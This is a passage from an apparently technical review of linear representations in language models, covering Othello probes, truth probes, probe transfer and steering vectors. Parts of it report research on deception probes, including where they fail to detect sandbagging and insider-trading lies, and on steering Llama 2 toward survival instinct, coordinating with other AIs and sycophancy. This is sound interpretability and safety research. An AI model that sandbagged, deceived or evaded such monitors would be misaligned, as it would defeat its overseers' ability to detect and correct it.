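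As with the analogy tests, part of the success comes from the scoring. Only the first token of an answer counts, and for 54 of 91 people, the model's answer about which university they attended began with "University". A map can match that token without any information about the person. Similarly, a map from names to genders has only two answers to choose from.

Each map is the sum of a term that depends on the subject, Ws, and a constant, b. Rohweder and colleagues also swapped the Ws terms between the maps for two relations with the same subjects. The country relations used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and the sport relations used 24 athletes. The table gives the number of correct answers.

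| Relation | Original map | Subject part from the other relation | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 12 of 22 | 12 | 0 |
| Country's largest city | 12 of 22 | 8 | 0 |
| Athlete's position | 19 of 24 | 21 | 7 |
| Athlete's sport | 22 of 24 | 21 | 6 |

The difference between "capital of" and "largest city of" therefore seems to lie mostly in the constant. This recovers part of the 2013 idea, since a relation can still correspond to a fixed vector, but the model adds that vector after applying a linear map that related questions can largely share. Four relations are too few to tell how general this is, and the capital map got only 12 of the 22 countries right, while the full model got them all right.

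Their main result is that one can partly predict how linear a relation will be without using the relation. They gave the model prompts of the form "Russia is known for" and used Jacobians to estimate which words each name made more likely. The country a city is in, for instance, ranks far higher on these lists than a person's father. The higher a relation's answers ranked, the better its linear map tended to work, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. In six other models the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

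### Facts that often appear together

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the training text. Lee and colleagues list the paper as the only one that analyses when the linear representation hypothesis holds. It covers 25 factual relations in GPT-J and two OLMo models, whose developers published the training data and copies of the models saved during training. The researchers counted how often each subject and its object, such as *France* and *Paris*, occurred in the same stretch of text. They then measured how often an edit through the linear map produced the intended answer.

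The success of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and object co-occurred, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency and 0.59 for the object's. Edits worked over 90% of the time, on average, for relations above these thresholds:

| Model | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | about 2,000 |
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | about 4,000 |

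A relation that passed the threshold early in training was already very likely to have a good linear map, though some relations below the threshold had one too. The link between frequency and map quality was strong enough that the researchers could use the quality of the linear maps to estimate roughly how often a term appeared in a different model's training data.

Word-vector offsets also come from co-occurrence statistics, but they don't require the two words of a pair to appear together. The most direct evidence for a specific fact, such as Warsaw being in Poland, comes from sentences that mention both words.

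The evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained a model with some of these sentences removed. The models also recalled relations with frequent pairs most accurately, so frequency may improve recall in general, with linearity as one result. Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link in OLMo-3-7B, where the faithfulness of the maps correlated at 0.46 with co-occurrence and 0.57 with the frequency of the object alone. Those are rank correlations for a different measure of success, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.82.

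### Paired matrices and rotations

Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara tested whether the relations between word pairs in BATS are linear in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (September 2026). They call a relation linear if there are matrices L and R such that Lx + Ry is zero exactly when the words with vectors x and y are related. They extended BATS to at least 100 pairs per relation and tested GloVe and two transformers, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. The error was zero for inflections and derivations in all three models. It averaged 0.45 to 0.47 for facts about the world and 0.81 to 0.92 for dictionary relations.

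The zeros are weak evidence because the researchers measured the error on the same pairs they used for fitting. Joining x and y gives a vector of at least 600 numbers, while a word-form relation has only 100 to 200 pairs. The fit therefore has enough freedom to map every pair to zero whatever the words mean, so randomly shuffled pairs would generally give zeros too.

Logic partly explains the larger errors. Suppose the pairs India–Hindi, India–English and Britain–English all give zero. Adding the first and third and subtracting the second shows that Britain–Hindi must also be zero, although Hindi isn't usually listed as a language of Britain. No set of word vectors could avoid this. The framework therefore needs held-out pairs and a shuffled control before we can learn much about the models from its scores.

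A relation could also be a rotation, like the step from one month to the next on a circle. In *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, Freenor and Alvarez (2025) applied this idea to sentence embeddings, which are vectors of length 1 that each represent a whole sentence. They studied negation, conditionals and politeness in seven languages.

For each pair, such as a sentence and its negation, they rotated the space so that the original sentence lay at a fixed reference point, then measured the change from there. They averaged these changes and rotated the average back to predict the negation of a new sentence. The mean cosine between predicted and actual vectors was 0.79 for negation, 0.78 for conditionals and 0.76 for politeness.

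The extra geometry made little difference. On a set of English sentence pairs, the new method scored 0.84 and a version of the average offset adapted to the sphere scored 0.83. The two also did about equally well across languages. A single rotation for all sentences scored 0.67 on the English set and at most 0.62 across languages. Neither comparison includes a score for leaving the sentence unchanged. That score could be high, because a sentence and its negation share most of their words, so their vectors may be close to begin with.

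### Swapping France for China

The analogy "France is to Paris as China is to Beijing" also contains a step from France to China. If a model represents countries as directions, the same step should change the answer to any question about the country. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They too used Jacobians, but averaged them over a thousand varied texts instead of examples of one relation. This gave them one direction for every word in the vocabulary at each layer. An activation's dot product with a word's direction estimates how strongly the activation inclines the model to produce that word, now or later in the text.

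To swap two concepts, they measured how much of each direction an activation contains and exchanged the two amounts. If the directions for *France* and *China* are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the activation (6, 1, 4) becomes (1, 6, 4). They made this change at every position in a band of intermediate layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". The same swap made the model answer with China's capital, language and continent.

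The swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. At double strength, it did so in 101. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. In most failures, the activation contained little of the original word's direction before the swap.

Swaps also worked on concepts that the prompt never named. When the researchers replaced the *spider* direction with the *ant* direction as the model processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such prompts, the swap succeeded 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the answers directly worked only in later layers. This suggests that the animal swap didn't work just because the *spider* direction contained some of the direction for *8*, since swapping the answers should then have worked at the same depth.

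This is good evidence that a single direction can supply a concept to many different computations, although the direction holds only part of what the model represents. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced *Spanish* with *French* while the model read questions about a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

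### Which colour belongs to which shape

These experiments mostly change one subject at a time, but a sentence can describe several things. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) point out in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that plain addition can't represent which property belongs to which thing. Suppose the four numbers in a vector stand for red, blue, square and circle. A red square is then (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue circle is (0, 1, 0, 1), which add up to (1, 1, 1, 1). A blue square, (0, 1, 1, 0), and a red circle, (1, 0, 0, 1), have the same sum. Even a non-linear probe couldn't distinguish the two scenes, because their vectors are identical.

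One remedy is to apply a different matrix to each object before adding, so that the scene becomes Ax + By. Suppose A copies the first object into the first half of an eight-number vector and B copies the second object into the other half:

| Scene | First object | Second object |
|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Blue square, red circle | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |

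The vectors now differ. A network doesn't need separate halves to do this, because two random rotations of a large space would keep the objects nearly as distinct. Attention does something similar when it uses linear maps to bring in information from earlier words.

The result is still a sum of directions, so it fits the 2022 definition of linear representation. But red now has two directions, one for each place in the scene. A probe trained on first objects could miss a red second object, and a vector that changes the first object's colour might not affect the second's. A network could instead give every combination, such as *red square*, its own direction, but 50 colours and 50 shapes would then need 2,500 directions.

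A transformer can also keep the objects at different positions in the text and mark which words belong together. Wattenberg and Viégas describe work from 2023 in which Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found signs of this in language models. In one part of the activation space, words that belong together have similar coordinates, like matching labels. For example, *red* and *square* might both have (0.3, 0.9) there, while *blue* and *circle* have (−0.7, 0.2). The labels could be different in the next text, so no fixed direction means "belongs to the square". Finding out which object is red requires comparing the activations at two positions, so a search for meaningful directions in single activations would miss this relation.

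## Reading concepts with linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a single activation encodes a given property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. To build one, a researcher runs a few thousand sentences through the model, saves the activation at a chosen layer and word for each, and labels it *singular* or *plural*. Without changing the model, a program then looks for weights w and a constant c that make w · h + c positive when the activation h comes from a plural sentence and negative when it comes from a singular one. The researcher then measures how often the sign is right on sentences that weren't used to fit the weights. For a quantity such as a date, the program fits w · h + c to the number itself.

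Alain and Bengio's 2016 probes were more accurate in the deeper layers of vision networks. But those networks end in a linear classifier for the same classes, so training had to make the classes linearly readable at the last layer. A probe is more informative about a property the network wasn't trained to predict.

### What a good score can hide

Researchers prefer weak probes because a powerful one could compute the answer itself. Even if the activations recorded only the words of a sentence, a large enough probe could learn to parse the sentence, so its success would reveal little about the model.

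Even a linear probe can learn a lot by itself, though. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to measure how much. A control task gives each word a fixed random label, such as 3 for *cat* and 7 for *run*, so a probe can do well only by memorising the labels. Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 90% on the control task, while another scores 95% and 60%. The second probe is better evidence that the model represents parts of speech, because it is less able to memorise. Another common check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, whose activations still carry some information about the input.

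Neither check rules out that the labels correlate with something else, such as sentence length. A network can also contain information it never uses, and a probe can't distinguish this from information the network does use.

Hewitt and Christopher Manning, also in 2019, used a probe to look for syntax trees, in which each word is linked to the word it depends on. In *dogs chase cats*, both nouns depend on the verb, so *dogs* is one step from *chase* and two from *cats*. They searched for a single linear map, the same for all sentences, that would make the squared distance between two words' activations equal the number of steps between the words. If the map sends *chase* to (0, 0), *dogs* to (1, 0) and *cats* to (0, 1), the squared distances are 1, 1 and 2, which match the steps. The probe recovered much of the tree structure from BERT, an early transformer, and much less from simpler baselines.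 The map is linear but the distances involve squaring, so the result is better evidence that syntax occupies part of the activation space than that each syntactic fact has its own direction.

### A model that learned Othello

The best-known test of linear probes uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of the moves doesn't directly give the colours on the board.

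Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer with 8 layers and 512 numbers per activation to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of squares played in each game, without the rules or the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorising games can't explain this, because a model trained without any game that opens with C4, one of the four possible first moves, still made an illegal prediction only 0.02% of the time.

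Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Their nonlinear probe was a small network with one hidden layer. The table gives each probe's lowest error across the model's layers.

| Othello network | Linear probe (% wrong) | Nonlinear probe (% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

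Discs cover about 53% of the squares on average. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colours at random would be wrong about 26% of the time, which is close to the linear probe's error on the untrained network. The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained network, so Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

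They also showed that the model used the information the nonlinear probe had decoded. To change a disc from black to white, they repeatedly adjusted the activation until the probe classified the disc as white, and did the same in later layers. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the changed board, even for boards that no legal game could produce.

### Mine and yours

A few months later, in March 2023, Neel Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* reported that the model does represent the board linearly. Nanda had noticed neurons that fired on every other move. One responded when D1 was white and E2 black on odd-numbered moves, and to the reverse on even-numbered moves. So he trained one linear probe on positions with Black to play and another on positions with White to play. Both were almost perfectly accurate, and their directions were nearly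 opposite. The model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, whichever colour that is.

This makes sense because the model has to predict moves for both players. If every disc on a board changes colour, Black's legal moves become White's, so a model that represents discs as *mine* and *yours* needs only one set of rules.

To see why a colour probe misses such a code, suppose square D3 holds a black disc that doesn't flip during the next move. Let m be the activation's reading along the "mine" direction for D3, where +1 means mine and −1 means yours.

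| Disc on D3 | Player about to move | m |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 |
| White | White | +1 |

The first two rows show successive moves. The disc is black in both, but m changes sign, so any weight w on m in a colour probe contributes +w at one move and −w at the next. Over a whole game these contributions cancel.

Adding whose turn it is as an input doesn't help a linear probe. Let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is, and let the probe's score be am + bt + c, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The scores in the two black rows, a + b + c and −a − b + c, add up to 2c, so 2c must be positive. The scores in the two white rows also add up to 2c, so 2c must also be negative, which is impossible for any choice of a, b and c.

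A nonlinear probe needs only two neurons to compute the colour from m and t. If r replaces negative numbers with zero, r(m + t − 1) + r(−m − t − 1) is 1 for both black rows and 0 for both white ones. Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probe of 2022 had learned something similar, and that the probe rather than the model had computed the colours.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) repeated the work more systematically. They trained a single probe on all moves with the labels *mine*, *yours* and *empty*, and tested it on 1,000 new games. At its best layer, the probe was 99.6% accurate, compared with 98.7% for the nonlinear colour probe and 75% for a linear colour probe.

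### Changing the board by adding a vector

To turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. They tested this on 1,000 positions. If the changed board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the model's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. The model averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it, slightly better than the 0.12 from the elaborate 2022 procedure.

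The edit had to cover enough layers, perhaps because later layers can still use what earlier layers added to the residual stream. Nanda's first attempts, which changed a single layer, were less reliable, and their success depended on the size of the change.

A linear code also made it possible to trace where some of the information comes from, because the reading along a direction is the sum of what each part of the network adds. Nanda and colleagues found that the first attention layer passes information to later positions about which squares players have used. It does this by adding vectors that point almost opposite to the "empty" directions, with an average cosine of −0.86. The researchers also found a direction for discs that had just flipped. Subtracting it reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

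The model uses more than the board. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than a complete and correct board. Near the end, almost every empty square is a legal move, so the model may have shortcuts. Editing the board still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports linear information about the board in another Othello model, which has only one layer and one attention head.

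### Was the linear code an advance prediction?

In September 2022, a month before the Othello paper, Elhage and colleagues published the general claim that networks store the features they use as directions. If so, a model that uses the board should contain some linear code for it. They did not mention Othello or imply that the code would label the pieces *mine* and *yours*.

Nanda wrote afterwards that he had expected a linear code for simpler features, but that the success of the edits had seemed moderate evidence against it. He also reported that Chris Olah, in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, had "pre-registered" a prediction that the nonlinear probe was computing its answer from an underlying linear code. Wattenberg, a co-author of the 2022 paper, had expected the code to be truly nonlinear. That would be a good advance prediction, since someone well informed disagreed with it, but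 Nanda heard about it second-hand and published it only with the result, and there seems to be no earlier public record.

The 2022 paper described a feature that a nonlinear probe could read and a linear probe could not, along with an edit that changed the model's behaviour. For a few months this looked like a refutation of the linear representation hypothesis. But the player about to move is fixed at any given move, so changing a disc from black to white also changes it from "mine" to "yours", or the reverse. The edit therefore showed that the model used the board, but not which description of the board it used.

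One objection to the hypothesis is that its defenders could explain away any failed probe by redefining the feature. Nanda and colleagues concede that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder". Suppose a neuron in a model of physics represents the square of the distance between two objects. It encodes distance nonlinearly, but it encodes squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity, linearly.

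In Othello, however, the new feature had to meet several conditions that it could easily have failed. *Mine* and *yours* follow from a short rule that is the same for all 64 squares and doesn't refer to the network. The probe also worked on new games. When the researchers added its directions to the network's activations, the rules of Othello determined which moves counted as correct. An arbitrary redefinition would probably not have reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

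The objection is stronger against the hypothesis in general. If *mine* and *yours* had also failed, researchers could have tried another description, and nobody had said how many failures would refute the hypothesis. The result is therefore strong evidence about this model, but a weaker test of the general hypothesis than it appears from the story.

In his 2024 update for Anthropic, Olah still counted the exchange between Li and Nanda as support for linear representation, even if features can have several dimensions. He reasoned that a probe tests for only one property, chosen beforehand.

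### Place, time and truth

A model trained on Othello benefits greatly from tracking the state of one small board. Ordinary language models have much more to represent, but researchers have also found many properties in them with linear probes. According to Lee and colleagues, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found linear representations of the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books in LLaMA-2 and Pythia models. The probes' performance improved up to about the middle layers and then levelled off.

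Truth is harder to test, because true and false statements can differ in many other ways. A common measure for truth probes is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for a probe that always ranks false statements above true ones.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated versions. By layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on the plain statements. But from layer 4 to layer 10, their AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0, meaning they systematically classified true statements as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of statement.

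One possible explanation is that the early layers represent whether the things in a sentence belong together. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" would then get similar scores, although only one of them is true. This resembles the Othello case, where a probe trained with Black to play gives inverted answers when White is to play. Both probes detect a real feature, but its relationship to the researcher's label can reverse. Testing only on more data of the same kind would not have revealed this reversal.

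Truth probes also transfer poorly to new subject matter. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a probe on each of several datasets in three models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Probes trained on one set of general-knowledge questions worked on other general-knowledge sets, but not in specialised domains. The paper concludes that truth has no universal geometry and that models use perpendicular subspaces for different domains. The failure to transfer is better evidence for this than the right angles, which are common among unrelated directions in high-dimensional spaces.

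*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) concludes that a simple supervised probe is enough to find the truth direction when a model represents truth distinctly, and that any inconsistency comes from the model rather than the probe.

### Lies in new situations

Developers would like to use probes to detect deception, so a probe needs to recognise lies unlike those in its training data. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography in a small Qwen model perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers. But all the lies came from the same prompt template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. Changing only the subject of the lies is an easy test of whether a probe generalises.

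In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on role-play scenarios in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three datasets of other situations. Two concern insider trading, and the third concerns sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The AUROC was 0.87 and 0.71 on the insider trading datasets and 0.61 on sandbagging.

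The model did contain the information. When Yoo and Skapars trained probes directly on each new dataset, using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most, the AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. They then searched those 100 directions for a few that transferred well. With 8 to 15 of them, a probe whose weights came only from role-play reached 0.93 on the harder insider trading set and 0.83 on sandbagging. The search used labelled examples from the new datasets, so these figures are an upper limit on what one could expect in practice, but they show that the original probe had put its weight on the wrong directions.

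Role-play data alone wasn't enough to identify the right directions. The directions the original probe relied on most were no better than the full activation. Yoo and Skapars therefore had another language model read the examples at both ends of each direction and judge how general the contrast was. Keeping the 19 highest-rated directions raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.88 on insider trading, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 on sandbagging. They tested one model and one training set, and didn't check whether changing the chosen directions affects what the model writes.

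A probe can fail to carry over to new data even with plenty of training examples. Many directions can separate the training data equally well, and nothing in the fitting procedure favors the most general one.

### From one model to another

Each model has its own coordinates, so a probe trained on one model won't work directly on another. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, translated probes between six models from four families, including Qwen, Gemma and Llama. They ran 600 ordinary sentences through two models, found the rotation that best matched one set of activations to the other, and rotated the probe the same way. The method needs no labels for the new model. It is much like the linear map that Mikolov and colleagues fitted between English and Spanish word vectors in 2013, except that a rotation also preserves lengths and angles.

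The translated probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the AUROC above 0.5 for properties of the prompt, such as whether a request is unsafe. On one safety dataset, the new model's own probe scored 0.98 and the translated one 0.97. For truthfulness, the translated probes kept only 86%.

The probe that scores best in its own model doesn't always score best after translation to another model. The simplest probe takes the difference between the average activations of the two groups. On truthfulness, it scored 0.87 in its own model and 0.82 after translation. A version that also made a small correction for how the activations vary scored 0.93 in its own model and 0.81 after translation. More flexible maps between models matched the 600 sentences better than a rotation did, but translated the probes less well. Alpman and Altun found that these maps shrink some directions much more than others, which distorts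 the probe.

The method was much weaker on sycophancy, where the probe had to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. The simple difference probe fell from 0.78 to 0.71, and logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe, fell from 0.82 to 0.62. This is partly because a prompt that makes one model give in may not affect another, so even a perfect translation of the first model's probe would give wrong answers about the second.

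An earlier attempt with smaller models also had mixed results. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. The probes worked reasonably well on most of the eight datasets, but not on those about programming code and language identity. Retraining them on the same features in the larger model restored their accuracy, so the features still contained the information even where the original probe weights no longer worked.

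## Changing behaviour by adding directions

In steering, a researcher adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs and checks whether the output changes. If the model represents flattery as a direction, adding more of that direction should make its answers more flattering. A linear probe, by contrast, reads a concept from an activation without changing the model.

### The recipe

To make a steering vector for flattery, a researcher collects pairs of texts in which the same question has a flattering answer and a frank one. The researcher runs all the texts through the model, saves the activations at one layer, and subtracts the average for the frank answers from the average for the flattering ones. While the model writes new text, the researcher adds a multiple of this difference to the activations at the same layer. A positive multiplier should make the answers more flattering, and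 a negative one franker. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes this method, usually called *difference-in-means*.

Suppose the flattering answers in two pairs have the activations (3, 1) and (2, 4), and the frank answers have (1, 0) and (0, 5). The differences are (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their average, the steering vector, is (2, 0). The changes in the second number cancel out. Adding 1.5 times the steering vector to the activation (1, 2) gives (4, 2), and the remaining layers continue from there. Pairing the answers differently would give the same steering vector, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages.

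Steering uses the same subtraction as *woman* minus *man*, but it compares whole contexts instead of single words. In 2013 a program looked for the word nearest to the sum, and the result depended heavily on excluding the words in the question as answers. In steering, the sum goes through the rest of the network, and researchers judge the text that comes out. This removes the need for the exclusion, but researchers have to pick the layer, the multiplier and the positions in the text, and they usually report the settings that worked best.

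### Love, hate and weddings

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) needed only one pair of prompts to compute a direction. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and added the difference near the start of a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", and the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

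They also made a wedding vector from the prompt "weddings" and a blank prompt. At the best layer, over 90% of the steered model's continuations contained words about weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. Steering also made the text more relevant to every other topic they tried except art.

In a harder test, they gave two newer models the beginnings of film reviews and tried to reverse the sentiment in the continuations. The table shows the share that had the intended sentiment.

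| Model | Positive to negative (%) | Negative to positive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 18 | 45 |
| OPT, prompted | 31 | 37 |
| OPT, steered | 43 | 56 |
| LLaMA-3 | 14 | 42 |
| LLaMA-3, steered | 27 | 67 |

Steering had a clear effect, though it failed in many cases and made the text less fluent. The effect on toxic language was smaller. The average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 in LLaMA-3.

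Turner and colleagues were surprised that a model could process such sums, since nobody had trained it to. They argued that steering was stronger evidence for linear features than probing, because it shows that the model uses the information. They were right that a probe can't show this. But they selected their most striking examples by trying pairs of prompts until some worked, then showing the most convincing of three continuations. They also listed vectors that had failed.

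### Hundreds of pairs

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the differences in activations over hundreds of pairs of texts to reduce noise. Both texts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter, "A" or "B". The researchers added the averaged vector at every position after the user's prompt.

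The tests covered seven behaviours, including corrigibility (here, accepting changes to oneself) and myopia (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later). The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat assigned to the answer matching each behaviour, over 50 new questions per behaviour. The last column gives results for the unsteered model when instructed to show the behaviour.

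| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | Instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Myopia | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

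Adding the vector increased six of the seven behaviours and slightly reduced sycophancy. It scored higher than the instruction on four behaviours, and using both gave the highest scores on five.

The vectors also affected free-form answers, which shows that they did more than make the model prefer one answer letter. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rating GPT-4 gave the answers for myopia rose from 1.65 to 4.38 on a ten-point scale. But the rating for refusal didn't change, and the rating for coordinating with other AIs rose whether the researchers added the vector or subtracted it.

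Panickssery and colleagues concluded that steering did little harm to the model's general knowledge. They tested this with two-choice questions, on which guessing would score 0.50. The model scored 0.63 without steering. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the score the most, to 0.57, a loss of nearly half the model's advantage over guessing. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reports that steering tends to make models perform worse, often by a lot, and that many papers don't measure this or underestimate it.

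### Concepts and inputs that don't steer

Steering can have the intended effect on average and still have the opposite effect on some inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) therefore measured the effect on each input separately in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used the multiple-choice recipe on 40 datasets and two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

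A question's *steerability* measures how much the vector shifts the model towards the answer that matches the behaviour. At each of seven multipliers of the vector, from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's score for the other answer is subtracted from its score for the matching one. Steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to these differences. If multipliers of −1, 0 and 1 give differences of −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the steerability is 1. It is negative if adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely. If half the questions in a dataset have a steerability of 3 and the other half −1, the average is also 1, so the vector would look moderately successful even though it makes the behaviour less likely on half the questions.

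Steerability varied widely within every dataset. In several, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs, and some behaviours hardly responded. Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. The researchers had balanced the training data so that "A" and "B" matched the behaviour equally often, yet some vectors worked much better when the matching answer was "A" and others when it was "B". Many also worked better towards "Yes" than towards "No".

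Steering tended to work well on the same datasets in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues considered several explanations for the behaviours that steering didn't change, but their results don't distinguish between them. The datasets might be poor, the models might not represent those behaviours linearly, or the models might represent what people call one behaviour as several different ones.

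They also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, to see whether vectors made without these instructions would still work. Vectors that had worked well before usually still did, though less strongly on average. The vectors tended to transfer better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is inconvenient because developers mostly want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do.

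Steering seems to work better for behaviours whose training pairs differ in a consistent direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering was more effective when the differences between the two activations in each pair had higher cosine similarity with one another. The mix of regular and irregular relations that Fournier and colleagues measured in word vectors therefore has a counterpart in language model steering.

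*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) keeps a main direction for each concept but drops the assumption that every input responds to it equally. It proposes that the effect of steering also depends on an activation's position at right angles to the main direction, so the same vector works in some sectors of the space and fails in others.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

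As a way to control a model, steering should be compared with simply asking for the behaviour. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested steering, prompting and fine-tuning (further training of the model's weights) on a benchmark called AxBench. The model had to follow ordinary instructions while working a given concept into its answers. Another language model rated each answer on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. A zero on any of these made the whole score zero.

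Prompting was best at changing behaviour, followed by fine-tuning, and difference-in-means vectors were much worse. But difference-in-means was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore be poor for changing it, as Park and colleagues' theory of the last layer also allows. Directions from sparse autoencoders also did badly, although Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, brought their performance close to that of one form of fine-tuning by choosing the directions more carefully.

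The comparison between prompting and steering doesn't refute linear representation. Prompting could work better even if the concept had a good direction, because a prompt can change each activation differently, while a steering vector changes them all in the same way. But the comparison does mean that steering's success in multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to choose one letter over another, was a poor guide to its success in longer answers.

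One remedy is to keep the direction fixed and vary the strength. A 2026 blog post described how the AI model GPT-6 Astra had improved a small Qwen model's mathematics by editing its weights directly, without training. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, showed that the edit was equivalent to steering. The small model often got stuck repeating itself, so Astra wrote short texts with and without repetition and found a direction that separated them. It then changed some weights to move the model's activations along this direction by an amount that depended on the activations themselves. Wang and colleagues got better results by training a second vector to set that amount.

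### One vector for four tasks

John Hewitt's *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports two experiments that challenge the usual interpretation of steering. The vectors come from optimisation instead of averaging. Gradient descent adjusts a vector until adding it makes the model more likely to produce example answers for a task, with a penalty for unnecessary changes to the model's other predictions. One task was to answer requests such as "Write a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop" in a negative tone.

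In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector to steer a model toward a different task at each of four strengths. At each strength, the vector steered for that task and not for the other three. This contradicts *intensity as scaling*, the part of the 2024 definition under which a longer vector represents more of the same feature. The model switched from one coherent task to another, rather than breaking down as any network can when the added vector is very large.

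In the second experiment, he trained two vectors that each steered the model toward a different task. When he added both at once, the model did an unrelated third task instead of either one. This contradicts *composition as addition*, which says that the sum of two features' vectors represents both features together.

A few ordinary neurons are enough to produce both effects. Let x and y be an activation's readings along two directions, and let r replace negative numbers with zero, as before. Suppose that three neurons each trigger a different task:

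| Vector added | r(x − y) | r(y − x) | r(x + y − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both, (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

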